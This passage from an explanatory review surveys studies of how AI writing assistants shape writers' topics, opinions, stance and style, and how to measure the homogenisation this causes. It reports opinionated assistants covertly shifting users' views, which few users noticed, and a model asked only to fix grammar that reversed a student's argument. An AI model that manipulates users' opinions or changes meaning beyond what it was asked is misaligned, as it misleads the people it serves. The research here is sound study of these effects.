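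To find out who contributed the ideas, an investigator needs evidence of how the prompt and the text were produced. Amin and colleagues recommend authenticated chat logs, revision histories and content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and changes. This evidence helps by ruling out some possible histories. Suppose the prompt and the essay about Bob are compatible with any contribution from 0 to 0.8. If a revision history shows that the student developed the argument over several drafts, and this rules out contributions below 0.6, the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

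The history has to cover how the draft was written, because a log that starts when the student pastes in a finished draft doesn't show where it came from. Even with a complete record, someone would still have to decide how much credit a verdict deserves compared with a well-chosen detail.

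## Influence on ideas, stance and style that shared wording does not show

A writer can reject an assistant's suggestion and still write about its topic. In one study, a participant saw a suggestion in favour of social media, disagreed with it, and wrote negatively about the same topic. The session log would show that the participant wrote every word, and the text's word-overlap score with the suggestion might be close to zero. But without the suggestion, the participant might have written about something else.

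### Reactive writing

Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people for *Reactive Writers* after each had written a short post on whether social media is good for society. They wrote with an assistant that suggested text at the cursor after a pause of about two seconds. The researchers had set the assistant to argue for one side, and told the writers this only after the interview. During the interview, they replayed each person's session and stopped at the suggestions to ask what the person had been thinking. From these accounts, they describe three stages they call attention capture, agreement-governed inclusion and post-hoc personalisation.

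A suggestion first captures the writer's attention, so they stop thinking about their next point and start reading the suggestion. One participant, a trained writer, tried to type too fast for the assistant to interrupt.

Most participants then decided whether to keep a suggestion by whether they agreed with it, which is a much easier test to pass than whether they would have said it themselves. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Some also took the polished prose as a sign of expertise, and one began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end.

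Participants personalised the accepted text as a last step. They shortened it, swapped in words they used more often, or added a story from their own lives, but they usually kept the main idea. One participant softened a claim that social media was good for society overall by deleting "overall", but did not change the subject. A reader who saw a writer's personal story would naturally assume that the point it supported was also the writer's.

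Bhat and colleagues call this pattern reactive writing, because the writer responds to ideas instead of starting with them. Participants felt in control throughout because they could reject or change any suggestion, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant offered. The interviews are good evidence of how this felt, but weaker evidence of what the assistant changed, because none of the participants knew what they would have written alone.

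### Little time saved

Bhat and colleagues looked for the same pattern on a larger scale in logs of 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment on the same topic, described in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). In that experiment, 829 of the writers had an opinionated assistant, which ran on GPT-3, a model now several generations old.

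On average, writers with the assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on the screen for about 110 seconds per session. The researchers calculated that the normal pauses of people writing alone would have kept suggestions on the screen for only 72 seconds, so people with the assistant stopped typing for around 40 extra seconds, probably to read and judge the suggestions.

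This fits the interviews, though an assistant that supplies 31% of the text wouldn't necessarily save 31% of the time. People also have to read the question and decide what they think, which the assistant may not speed up. The estimate is also imprecise. For the assistant that favoured social media, the data are consistent with a saving of 2 to 36 seconds.

### Suggested topics in the writers' own sentences

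If people build on an assistant's ideas, the topics it suggests should appear in sentences they typed themselves. Bhat and colleagues used language models to sort the suggestions and the writers' text into 20 topics, such as loneliness, bullying and staying in touch with friends. They then tested whether people wrote more about the topics suggested to them, first counting all the text and then only the words the writers had typed.

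| What changes | All text | Writers' own words |
|---|---|---|
| Topic's share of the text when its share of suggestions rises by 10 percentage points | +6.4 points | +2.4 points |
| Words on a topic for each suggestion about it | +4.43 | +1.95 |
| Odds that a topic appears at all after at least one suggestion about it | × 3.97 | × 1.65 |

Suppose a topic appears in 20% of essays whose writers saw no suggestion about it. Multiplying the odds by 3.97 raises this share to about 50%. If the 20% counts only essays where the topic appears in the writers' own words, multiplying the odds by 1.65 raises it to about 29%.

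These figures don't show how much of the relationship the assistant caused. Its suggestions continued whatever the writer had just typed, so someone who began a sentence about loneliness would tend to get suggestions about loneliness. People who wrote for longer also had time to see more suggestions and to cover more topics. Some topics, such as friends and family, are common in essays about social media even without an assistant. These calculations don't subtract the overlap from such common topics, as Welzel and Vincent's no-AI baseline would.

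The randomly assigned groups provide better evidence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without AI, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. But this comparison includes text they accepted from the assistant. The evidence that suggestions changed what people typed themselves comes mainly from the correlations and the interviews, and Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal".

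### Assistants that change what people think

Jakesch and colleagues had already used all 1,506 sessions to test whether an opinionated assistant could change people's views as well as their posts. They randomly assigned people to write with an assistant that favoured social media, one that criticised it, or none. Another 500 people labelled the opinion in each sentence. Among people writing alone, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good for society. The favourable assistant about doubled the odds of such a sentence, which would raise the figure to roughly 44%. The critical assistant doubled the odds of a critical sentence.

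In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant moved answers the other way by a similar amount. Even when the assistant opposed their view, only 30% of people noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, and about 20% thought it had influenced their argument.

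Paid participants' desire to finish quickly is unlikely to explain all of the shift in their posts toward the assistant's side. On a scale from −1 to 1, the shift was 0.38 among people who took less than 160 seconds and still 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Participants chose how long to spend, so this difference doesn't prove that taking more care halves the effect.

The 2023 experiment did not record what people thought beforehand. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a newer study in which Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked 1,097 people for their views weeks before a writing task on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who then wrote with a biased assistant based on GPT-4 moved towards its position, while people who wrote alone didn't move. So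 the effect isn't confined to GPT-3 or to one fairly mild question about social media.

In a separate experiment with 1,485 people, the assistant favoured standardised testing in schools. Participants' views ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. Reading a list of the AI's arguments before writing had a weaker effect, which suggests that the arguments alone don't explain the shift.

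About 30% of the people who had this assistant accepted none of its text, and Dolan reports that their views shifted too. Scientific American describes the same pattern across the study's other topics. People who reject every suggestion aren't a random group. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted nothing probably leaned against its view from the start. This bias would tend to hide a shift towards the assistant's view. If the result holds, an assistant can change someone's opinion even when they use none of its wording.

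Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects, so how long the change lasts is unknown. They also can't say why it happens. People may infer their opinions from what they have just written or change their opinions to match it, or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily.

### Essays that take no side

All these researchers had told their assistants which side to take. In one experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai and colleagues instead used an ordinary chatbot, GPT-4o mini. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to the chatbot. Of these, 28 either didn't use it to generate text or used it for less than 40% of the essay. The other 27 were heavy users.

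Another model, GPT-4o, labelled each essay as for, against or neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without AI. This is a relative increase, for example from 30% of essays to 51%. The paper's introduction describes a "70% change" in stance, which could wrongly suggest that 70% of the essays changed sides.

A more serious problem is that the study assigned access to the chatbot at random, but participants chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no strong opinion about money might be more willing to let an AI write the essay and more likely to hand in a neutral one. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. If light users wrote neutral essays as often as people without AI, the increase in neutral essays would shrink from 69% to about 34% in that comparison, and with only 100 people, an effect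 that size could easily be due to chance.

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the AI-generated essays failed to express people's real opinions. That may be true, but the questionnaires they describe were about AI, creativity and whether the AI's writing suited the participants, not about money and happiness. A neutral essay could have accurately described what its writer thought.

A much larger study, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), found that AI help made people seem more opinionated. In the study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. An AI then wrote a version based on each person's rating of the proposal, bullet points or full paragraph, which the person could edit until it reflected their opinion. Readers who didn't know about the AI rated the writers of the AI-assisted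 paragraphs as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, out of 100. The writers had edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs.

The two results may differ because the AI received different information. Röttger and colleagues always gave it the writer's position, whereas people in the essay trial could ask for an essay without stating a view. A chatbot may cover both sides when it isn't given a position, but argue a position it is given more forcefully than the person would. Neither study tested this explanation, and they also measured stance differently. Still, their different results are a good reason not to assume that AI always pushes people towards the middle, or always away from it.

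### When the request is only to fix the grammar

Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether writers can avoid these effects by finishing a draft alone and asking the AI only to tidy it up. They used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Each student had written a draft, received comments from an expert, and revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with five different instructions: improve the essay generally, make minimal edits, fix only the grammar, complete the essay, or expand it.

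This design comes unusually close to showing what the text would have been without AI, because the human and AI revisions start from the same draft. The models changed the drafts far more than the students did. One measure compares how often each word appears in two texts, with 0 meaning identical frequencies. Most students' revisions differed from their drafts by 0.2 to 0.3. Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.476, even though it changed the essays' meaning less than the other models did, by the researchers' measure.

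That comparison is a little unfair, because a request to improve or expand an essay can be expected to produce a lot of new text. Requests for minimal edits are a better test, and even then the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56% and increased adjectives by 40 to 87%. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Losing pronouns matters in an opinion essay because "I" and "my" often introduce the writer's own experience.

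A student had written that the perks of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the cons, so perhaps America wasn't ready for them. In a grammar-only edit, Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits. It also deleted "perhaps" but kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready, which no longer followed.

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran the models without the expert comments and report that the shifts were generally larger. This is evidence against the explanation that the models shifted the essays by acting on the comments' advice about evidence and reasoning, despite the instruction to fix only the grammar. The evidence about meaning comes mostly from selected examples and from embeddings, which are poor at telling agreement from disagreement. The paper describes changed conclusions as frequent but doesn't count how many of the 86 essays ended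 up with a different one.

Reader ratings in Röttger and colleagues' study provide some independent support. The AI still changed readers' impressions of the writers when it had the full paragraph, but by less than when it had only a numerical rating. Across 20 ratings on a 100-point scale, the average change was 6.0 points when the AI was told to "improve" the paragraph, 4.8 when it was told to "rewrite" it, and 10.5 when it had only the numerical rating.

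### Making an AI's draft sound like you

Writers can also start with an AI's draft and edit their own voice into it. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, tested this with 81 people on writing where voice matters most, such as wedding vows, apologies and eulogies. Each person wrote two texts alone. For each of four more, they supplied the details, received a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini, and edited it for at least two minutes.

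To measure style, the researchers used an embedding model designed to place texts by the same author close together, even when the subjects differ. On tasks where people gave personal style the highest importance, editing raised the text's average similarity to their own unassisted writing from about 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered its similarity to other AI-written text from 0.73 to 0.69. This closed roughly two-fifths of the gap between the two similarities, but the finished texts were still closer to the AI's style than to the writer's.

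The writers disagreed with the embedding scores. They rated the edited texts as just as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone, and rated the AI's original drafts lower. Across the AI-assisted texts, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.24 with the embedding scores. When asked how they would like to write such texts in future, most (58) chose to edit an AI's draft, while 20 chose to write alone and 3 chose to use the draft as it was.

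Two examples from Baumler and colleagues show how much the results varied. One person edited an apology for shouting at a friend in a restaurant, changing "behavior" to "behaviour" and adding a wry remark about having caused a scene. The text's similarity to that person's own writing rose by 0.20, and an AI detector's rating changed from almost certainly AI-written to almost certainly not. Another person made small changes to wedding vows, including a new opening that addressed "my soon to be husband". The vows became slightly less similar to that person's own writing, and the detector's score didn't change.

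### Is the metric or the writer the better judge of voice?

The metric does detect some of what distinguishes one person's writing from another's. Baumler and colleagues used it to match an unassisted text to the same person's other text among 81 candidates. It ranked the right one first 45% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. That is still less than half the time, so the metric isn't reliable enough to settle a dispute about a single person's text.

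It's also unclear how similar an edited text should be to its writer's unassisted texts. People wrote those for different tasks, and someone's wedding vows may not sound much like their apology. AI drafts tend to resemble one another (a later section covers this), so an edited text could score closer to AI writing partly for that reason. A fairer target would be the similarity between two texts that the same person wrote alone for different tasks. Baumler and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements may underestimate how well people captured their own style.

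Features the writer wouldn't want can also improve the score on this metric. Baumler and colleagues found that nonstandard edits, including possible typos, made texts more similar to the person's unassisted writing. A spelling mistake may help identify an author, but few people would consider it part of the voice they want in a eulogy.

The writers' ratings could easily reflect their effort, or how much better the text was than the draft, because they had just spent several minutes working on it and knew which texts had started as AI drafts. People do notice when they have lost their voice almost entirely. In the essay trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy AI users said their essays were much less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with the result as people who had written without AI. Writers probably find it harder to notice what remains of the AI's style after careful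 editing.

Writers can also approve of AI text that distorts their views in a way they object to in principle. Röttger and colleagues found that most writers didn't want AI to make their political views seem more extreme, yet they preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers had the AI produce several paragraphs and chose the one they predicted would exaggerate least. This cut the exaggeration by about 55%, but writers preferred the AI's paragraph less often, in 48.8% of cases instead of 58.9%. The less exaggerated paragraphs also seemed less clear and confident, so people may have been accepting some exaggeration to get better prose.

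The writer should decide whether a text is good enough to send, because only the writer knows what it is supposed to express. A couple who are happy with their edited vows can use them regardless of how an embedding model scores the changes. But writers are poor judges of how much the AI changed. In several of these experiments, people felt in control or saw no influence while their topics and opinions moved towards the assistant's. A comparison with unassisted writing is therefore better evidence of the AI's influence than the writer's own impression, even with an imperfect metric.

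The metric doesn't measure how the text will sound to someone who knows the writer well, and the writer can't judge this either. Baumler and colleagues didn't ask any such readers, whose judgement may matter most for an apology or a eulogy. A simple test would be to show close friends an edited AI draft and an unassisted text on the same subject, and ask which sounds more like the writer.

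## Measuring how alike different writers become

If many couples edit their wedding vows from similar AI drafts, the vows may end up resembling one another, even if each couple is happy with the result. To measure this, researchers have to compare the finished texts with each other. Scoring each text against the AI's suggestion, as Welzel and Vincent did, doesn't measure it.

### A toy model of a shared suggestion

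A toy model shows how the two kinds of similarity are related. Suppose each essay's verdict on Bob is scored from 0 (he was a fool to wait) to 10 (he was wise to wait). Working alone, Ana would write an essay that scores 2 and Ben would write one that scores 10. Both see an AI paragraph that scores 6, and each moves a quarter of the way towards it. Ana ends up at 3 and Ben at 9, so the gap between them shrinks from 8 to 6.

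In general, a writer who would have been at x alone, and who moves a fraction a of the way towards a suggestion at s, ends up at (1 − a)x + as. If two writers see the same suggestion, s cancels out when we subtract one position from the other:

new gap = (1 − a) × old gap

With a = 0.25, every gap shrinks by a quarter, wherever the suggestion lies. The same formula works for embeddings with hundreds of numbers. Variance, the average squared distance from the group's mean, falls further, to (1 − a)² = 0.56 of its original size. A 44% fall in variance and a 25% fall in distance can therefore describe the same change.

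If the writers see different suggestions, the gap between the suggestions matters too:

new gap = (1 − a) × old gap + a × gap between suggestions

Suppose Ana sees a paragraph at 4 and Ben sees one at 8. They end up at 2.5 and 9.5, a gap of 7, which restores half of the difference that the shared suggestion removed. But if Ana sees the one at 8 and Ben sees the one at 4, the gap is 5, smaller than if both had seen the same text.

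Giving writers varied suggestions at random therefore helps only on average, and only a little. If the suggestions vary as much as the unaided essays do, typical distances between essays still fall by about 21%, instead of 25%. To preserve all the original variety, the suggestions would have to suit the individual writers or vary far more than the unaided essays do.

### Ways to score a collection of texts

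The most direct measure is average pairwise similarity. A program scores how similar each text is to every other text in the group, then averages the scores. If essays A and B have a similarity of 0.9, A and C have 0.5, and B and C have 0.4, the group's average is 0.6. Each essay can also be given its own score, which is its average similarity to the others. A's is 0.7, B's is 0.65 and C's is 0.45, so C is the most unusual of the three.

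The similarity score can be any of those already described, such as word overlap or the cosine of two embeddings, and the average has the same faults as the score it is based on. The texts should answer the same question, since two essays about school will look alike whoever helped to write them. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, therefore compared essays only with others on the same topic.

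N-gram diversity is the number of different n-grams across a whole collection of texts divided by the total number of n-grams. "Bob kept his promise" and "Jimmy kept his promise" contain six 2-grams between them, four of them different, so the score is 4/6 = 0.67. A higher score means more variety. Longer collections tend to repeat a larger share of their n-grams, which lowers the score, so a fair comparison needs collections of similar size.

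The compression ratio works on a similar principle. A program such as gzip shrinks a file by storing a repeated passage once and pointing back to it. The ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size, and it rises as the texts repeat one another more. Both measures depend only on wording.

Padmakumar and He tried to count the points that writers made. They had a language model summarise each essay as a list of about seven key points, and a program then grouped similar points, using shared wording to measure similarity. The number of groups divided by the number of points gives the fraction that are unique. This fraction depends heavily on how similar two points must be to count as one. For people writing alone, it was 98% under the strictest rule and 54% under the loosest.

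Researchers can also score every text on one feature of style, such as complexity, and calculate the variance of the scores. This is easy to interpret, but it covers only the chosen feature, so equally complex essays could still defend different positions.

### Fifty writers and 1,225 pairs

A standard t-test, which compares two averages, assumes that the scores are independent, but pairwise scores are not, because each text appears in many pairs. Fifty writers produce 1,225 pairs of texts, and one unusual text lowers 49 of the pair scores. If half of the variation in the scores arises because some writers are more typical than others, and the other half is peculiar to each pair, the correct standard error, which expresses the uncertainty in the group's average, is about five times the one calculated by treating all 1,225 scores as independent.

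Giving each writer one average score only partly solves the problem, because each score still depends on every other writer's text. If the scores vary mainly because some writers are more typical than others, a t-test on the 50 averages produces a standard error about half as large as it should be.

Jo and Raghavan avoid this with a method called the jackknife. They remove one writer, along with all of that writer's pairs, and recalculate the group's average similarity. They repeat this for every writer. If the average changes a lot depending on who is missing, the estimate is uncertain. In its usual form, the calculation is

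(standard error)² = (n − 1)/n × sum of (D₋ᵢ − D̄)²

where n is the number of writers, D₋ᵢ is the average similarity without writer i, and D̄ is the mean of all those recalculated averages.

### The early experiments

Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 argumentative essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained on human feedback. With either model, writers had to request suggestions at least five times but didn't have to accept any.

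InstructGPT made the essays more alike, and GPT-3 had no significant effect. The average similarity of the key points, on a word-based score from 0 to 1, was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. The share of repeated 5-grams rose from 0.9% for people writing alone to 2.3% with InstructGPT.

Writers took about a third of their text from the model, whether it was GPT-3 (36%) or InstructGPT (32%). In the toy model's terms, both groups moved about equally far towards the suggestions, but GPT-3's suggestions were more varied. Padmakumar and He found that the parts people wrote themselves were no more alike with AI help than without it, so the loss of variety came mainly from the text InstructGPT supplied. They used ordinary t-tests for the similarity scores, which probably made those results look more certain than they were. They also found less variety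 with InstructGPT in a test of unique key points, which compared the real difference with differences produced by shuffling.

Doshi and Hauser's short-story experiment is the best-known example of AI assistance having different individual and collective effects. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) recounts that evaluators rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative, but that the stories were more alike.

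A follow-up, *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), suggests that much of this similarity came from the particular ideas the AI offered. Researchers gave an AI ten different personas and had it generate 300 story plots. People who used these plots wrote stories that were about as varied as those by people without AI. There was some evidence of extra variety when each writer saw only one plot.

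### Indian and American writers

The same suggestion may also be closer to one group's usual writing than to another's. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Participants wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half had inline suggestions from GPT-4o.

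The researchers didn't tell the model to favour either culture, but its most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival. With these suggestions, Indian participants wrote more like Americans. Even when they wrote about Indian food and festivals, some described them as an outsider might. In preliminary tests, the model offered Indian suggestions once the text contained Indian context, so someone who had typed "Diwali" would probably get more suitable help than someone who had typed only "My favourite festival is".

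Indian participants also took more of their text from the AI, an average of 53% compared with 42% for Americans. One might expect the opposite if the suggestions suited them less. Agarwal and colleagues mention that people writing in a second language may find suggestions more appealing.

Some of the statistics deserve less confidence than the examples. Agarwal and colleagues report that, without AI, essays by Indians were slightly more alike than essays by Americans, with p below 0.001. But the test treated 2,728 pairwise similarity scores as independent when they came from only 53 people. The comparisons between writing with and without AI use the same kind of score, so they may have the same problem.

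A related mistake affects the finding that Indians modified suggestions in more of their tasks (63.5% compared with 59.4%). The researchers drew 100 random resamples of the data for each country and ran a t-test that treated each resample as a new observation. With enough resamples, any difference would look significant. Judging by the spread they report, the gap is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

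### Two trials with free use of a chatbot

In these earlier experiments, people received story ideas or inline completions and couldn't ask the AI to revise anything. Jo and Raghavan gave people a general chatbot, GPT-5 mini, and let them use it as they liked. In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the other, 400 wrote pitches for a digital camera. Both trials had narrow word limits, so differences in length are less likely to have distorted the similarity scores.

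The researchers randomly assigned half of each sample to write alone and half to write with the chatbot, which they had to consult at least once. They also varied whether people expected a bonus for quality or for originality. For the stories, the quality group imagined a writing class, with a bonus for anyone whose work met a published standard. The originality group imagined a competition with thousands of entries, with bonuses only for the most original. While writing, people didn't know that everyone in their trial would receive the same bonus.

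The story writers planned their plots before they could use the AI, so this trial mostly tests how a chatbot affects how people tell a story. It may understate the effect of getting ideas from a chatbot.

Most people with the chatbot asked it for a complete draft at some point (91% of the story writers and 83% of the pitch writers). Across the embedding measures, the first drafts it wrote were on average 43% more similar to one another than the texts people submitted. Many of the story drafts opened with the narrator waking up somewhere.

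Editing did not remove all of the similarity. Jo and Raghavan compared the final texts of people with and without AI using seven embedding models, in two reward groups and two trials, which makes 28 tests. The AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike in 19 of them. The effect was more consistent in the quality groups (12 of 14 tests) than in the originality groups (7 of 14). The seven models are different measures of the same texts, so the 28 tests are not independent.

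The table gives the results for one popular embedding model, all-MiniLM-L12-v2. The middle columns show how much more alike the texts were than texts people wrote alone for the same reward.

| Task and reward | First AI drafts | Final texts | Share of the excess that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, quality | +0.196 | +0.062 | 32% |
| Stories, originality | +0.221 | +0.043 | 20% |
| Pitches, quality | +0.173 | +0.117 | 68% |
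| Pitches, originality | +0.157 | +0.030 | 19% |

The percentages have margins of error of about 18 to 23 points either way, but the contrast between the two pitch groups is still large. First drafts were about equally alike in both groups, but the originality group removed most of the extra similarity, while the quality group removed only about a third.

In the pitch trial, the AI-assisted texts were significantly more varied in the originality group than in the quality group on six of the seven embedding models. In the story trial, most of the differences were in the same direction, but none was significant at the 0.05 level. That trial had only 50 people in each group, compared with 100 in the pitch trial. Stories also leave more room for variety, whatever writers are rewarded for.

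The pitch writers in the quality group earned points for including the camera's specifications, which would make their texts more alike even without AI. But among people writing without AI, the originality reward made a significant difference on only three of the seven models. Jo and Raghavan also tested directly whether the reward had a larger effect on people with AI, and found that it did on three models, in an analysis they label exploratory. So the reward probably did help people resist the AI's influence, and its effect was not just due to what the instructions asked them to include.

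The originality group still used the chatbot but copied less from it. By the phrase-matching adoption score described earlier, the median pitch writer in the originality group took 67% of the final text from the AI, compared with 87% in the quality group. Longer prompting doesn't seem to explain the added variety. Story writers in the originality group spent up to 50% more time writing prompts but gained little variety, while pitch writers spent hardly any extra time and gained a lot. Jo and Raghavan conclude that most of the recovered variety came from people's own edits.

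Among the story writers, low adopters produced texts about as varied as those by people writing alone, while high adopters' stories were more alike. The researchers didn't assign people to adopt more or less, so this doesn't prove that copying caused the difference. The high adopters also had more experience writing with AI (1.84 versus 1.26 on a scale from 0 to 4). They evidently hadn't learned from it how to get more distinctive work out of the tool, though they may have wanted something else, such as a cleaner text.

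An AI judge, which agreed well with a human reader on a sample of 40 stories, gave the originality groups somewhat lower marks for technical quality. But when Jo and Raghavan compared pitches with the same mark, those from the originality group were still more varied at every mark from 5 to 8 out of 8, so worse writing alone doesn't explain the extra variety.

### When a model rewrites the whole text

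People in these trials could keep editing until they were satisfied. Other researchers have measured the effect of accepting every change by having a model rewrite many existing texts with no person involved.

The largest such project is *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* by Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. It covers more than 880,000 texts, about 778,000 of them in an analysis of trends over time. Its best-known result, that AI rewriting reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21 to 50%, comes from a separate controlled test on 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of scientific papers, all written before the release of ChatGPT.

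In that test, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 rewrote the texts under neutral instructions, such as to rephrase them or correct their grammar. The test compares each text with its own rewrite, so differences between writers or subjects can't explain the change. In the toy model, a fall in variance of 21 to 50% would mean that each text moved 11 to 29% of the way to a shared target.

Ten of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and type of text in the main results show a significant fall in variance, including one of about 18%, slightly below the published range. Another shows a fall that could be due to chance. In the last, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of scientific abstracts, variance rose by 23%. Two very similar instructions to the same model can therefore have opposite effects on variety. The models tested are several generations old.

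Sourati and colleagues also tested whether AI rewriting hides an author's traits. Classifiers trained on the original texts to predict an author's age group scored 0.351 on those texts and 0.260 on the rewritten ones, compared with 0.244 for random guessing. On the rewritten texts, classifiers still predicted gender, political affiliation and personality clearly better than chance. The classifiers were not trained on AI-edited prose, which may explain some of the drop, and retraining them might recover part of it.

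*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) reported more mixed results. The researchers had GPT-5 mini revise 1,375 student essays on car-free cities or the US Electoral College, each under three separate instructions: improve the essay, strengthen its argument, or rewrite it freely. They added a matching set written entirely by AI, then had GPT-5 score all 6,875 essays, including the originals, on several features, mostly on a scale of 1 to 5.

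| Feature | Improve | Strengthen argument | Rewrite freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between ideas (cohesion) | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Departure from standard structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of perspectives | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

The figures are changes in variance, so a negative figure means the essays became more alike on that feature. The clearest effect was on cohesion. Under the simplest instruction, the least cohesive third of the essays rose from an average of 2.1 to 4.1, while the most cohesive third rose from 3.5 to 4.1. A teacher might welcome this, since few people value variety in cohesion. Asking for a stronger argument made the essays more varied in depth of argument, while the vaguer instructions made them less so.

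A wider spread of scores doesn't necessarily mean more variety in what the essays contain. Suppose the AI added the same counterargument about rural voters to half of the Electoral College essays. Those essays would score higher for range of perspectives, which could raise the variance even though they now shared an argument. Inoshita and colleagues scored how many viewpoints each essay included and how well it combined them, so their scores don't show whether students included different viewpoints from one another.

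The drop in cohesion variance could also partly reflect how GPT-5 scored the essays. If it gives about 4 to any essay with clear paragraphs and connecting words, it will miss differences that a human reader might notice. Students also took no part in the revision, since the researchers sent the instructions themselves and kept whatever came back.

### Trends in published writing

Controlled rewriting shows how a model changes a text, but not whether real-world writing has become more uniform. To measure uniformity, Sourati and colleagues tracked the monthly variance of writing complexity in Reddit stories, local news articles from the publisher Patch, and computer science abstracts. The data run from 2018 to November 2024, except for the news articles, which end a year earlier.

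After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the trend in variance turned more sharply downwards in all three collections, though variance in the abstracts had already been falling for years. Only the news articles had a significant immediate drop, although SCIMEX's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a press notice for the study, describes a sharp drop in variability when ChatGPT appeared. It is doubtful that enough local journalists adopted ChatGPT quickly enough to cause the immediate drop in the news articles.

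Sourati and colleagues also used a detector to estimate how many texts each month were mostly AI-written, then ran a Granger causality test. Despite its name, this test checks only whether past values of one series help to predict another, beyond what the other's own past predicts. AI use helped to predict variance in the abstracts and the Reddit stories but not in the news articles, the one collection with an immediate drop. The Reddit and news models used the previous 20 months of values, which is a lot to estimate from 83 and 71 months of data.

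This evidence doesn't prove that AI caused the decline. A change in who posts on Reddit, or in what a forum's moderators allow, could have reduced the variety of stories during the same months. The controlled test shows that AI rewriting can reduce variety, which makes AI a plausible cause, but it doesn't show how much of the decline AI caused.

A later study, *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026), found a different pattern in one field. It analysed the full text of 14,262 papers published from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. The prose became denser and harder to read, but the vocabulary became more varied. Words typical of AI writing peaked around 2024 and then declined.

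Papers can use a more varied vocabulary and still become more alike, since they could all draw on the same larger set of words. The amount of phrasing they share is a more relevant measure. It began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, and was back at its historical level by 2026. Kosch and colleagues conclude that AI sped up an older trend towards dense prose and did not make CHI papers uniform. Shared phrasing may have fallen because writers learned to remove phrases that readers associate with AI, or because newer models use fewer of them. The overall trend doesn't show which of these happened, or how varied the papers would have been without AI.

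### The average effect across studies

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with generative AI and people working without it. The studies covered ideas, writing and visual art. A conference paper on the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average effect at d = 0.334, which is small but statistically significant. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen similarity score from the AI group would be higher than one from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

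The effect was strongest when people had to generate ideas for a defined problem, such as improving public transport (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). It was weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. This seems reasonable, because a defined problem has fewer obvious answers and a chatbot is likely to offer the same ones to everyone.

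de Rooij and Biskjaer found no sign that a tendency to publish only positive results explained the effect. Their statistical model also accounts for the fact that many of the 61 results came from the same studies. It wouldn't correct an original study that had treated pairs of texts as independent, however, so the true uncertainty may be greater than it appears. The average also describes only the situations researchers have chosen to study. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that these cover a small number of fixed combinations of AI systems, tasks and users.

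A few of the studies gave people a new task after they had stopped using the AI, and their work still tended to be more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary. If it holds up, carryover will be a wider problem in future experiments, because people who write without AI in the laboratory may already have picked up habits from using it elsewhere.

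## Deciding when adoption is overreliance

Overreliance is reliance that does harm, and similarity scores don't measure harm. Two people could submit the same AI-generated paragraph unchanged and get identical scores, even if one was sitting an exam and the other was trying out the software. If only the exam-taker's use is worrying, no cut-off score can separate the two cases.

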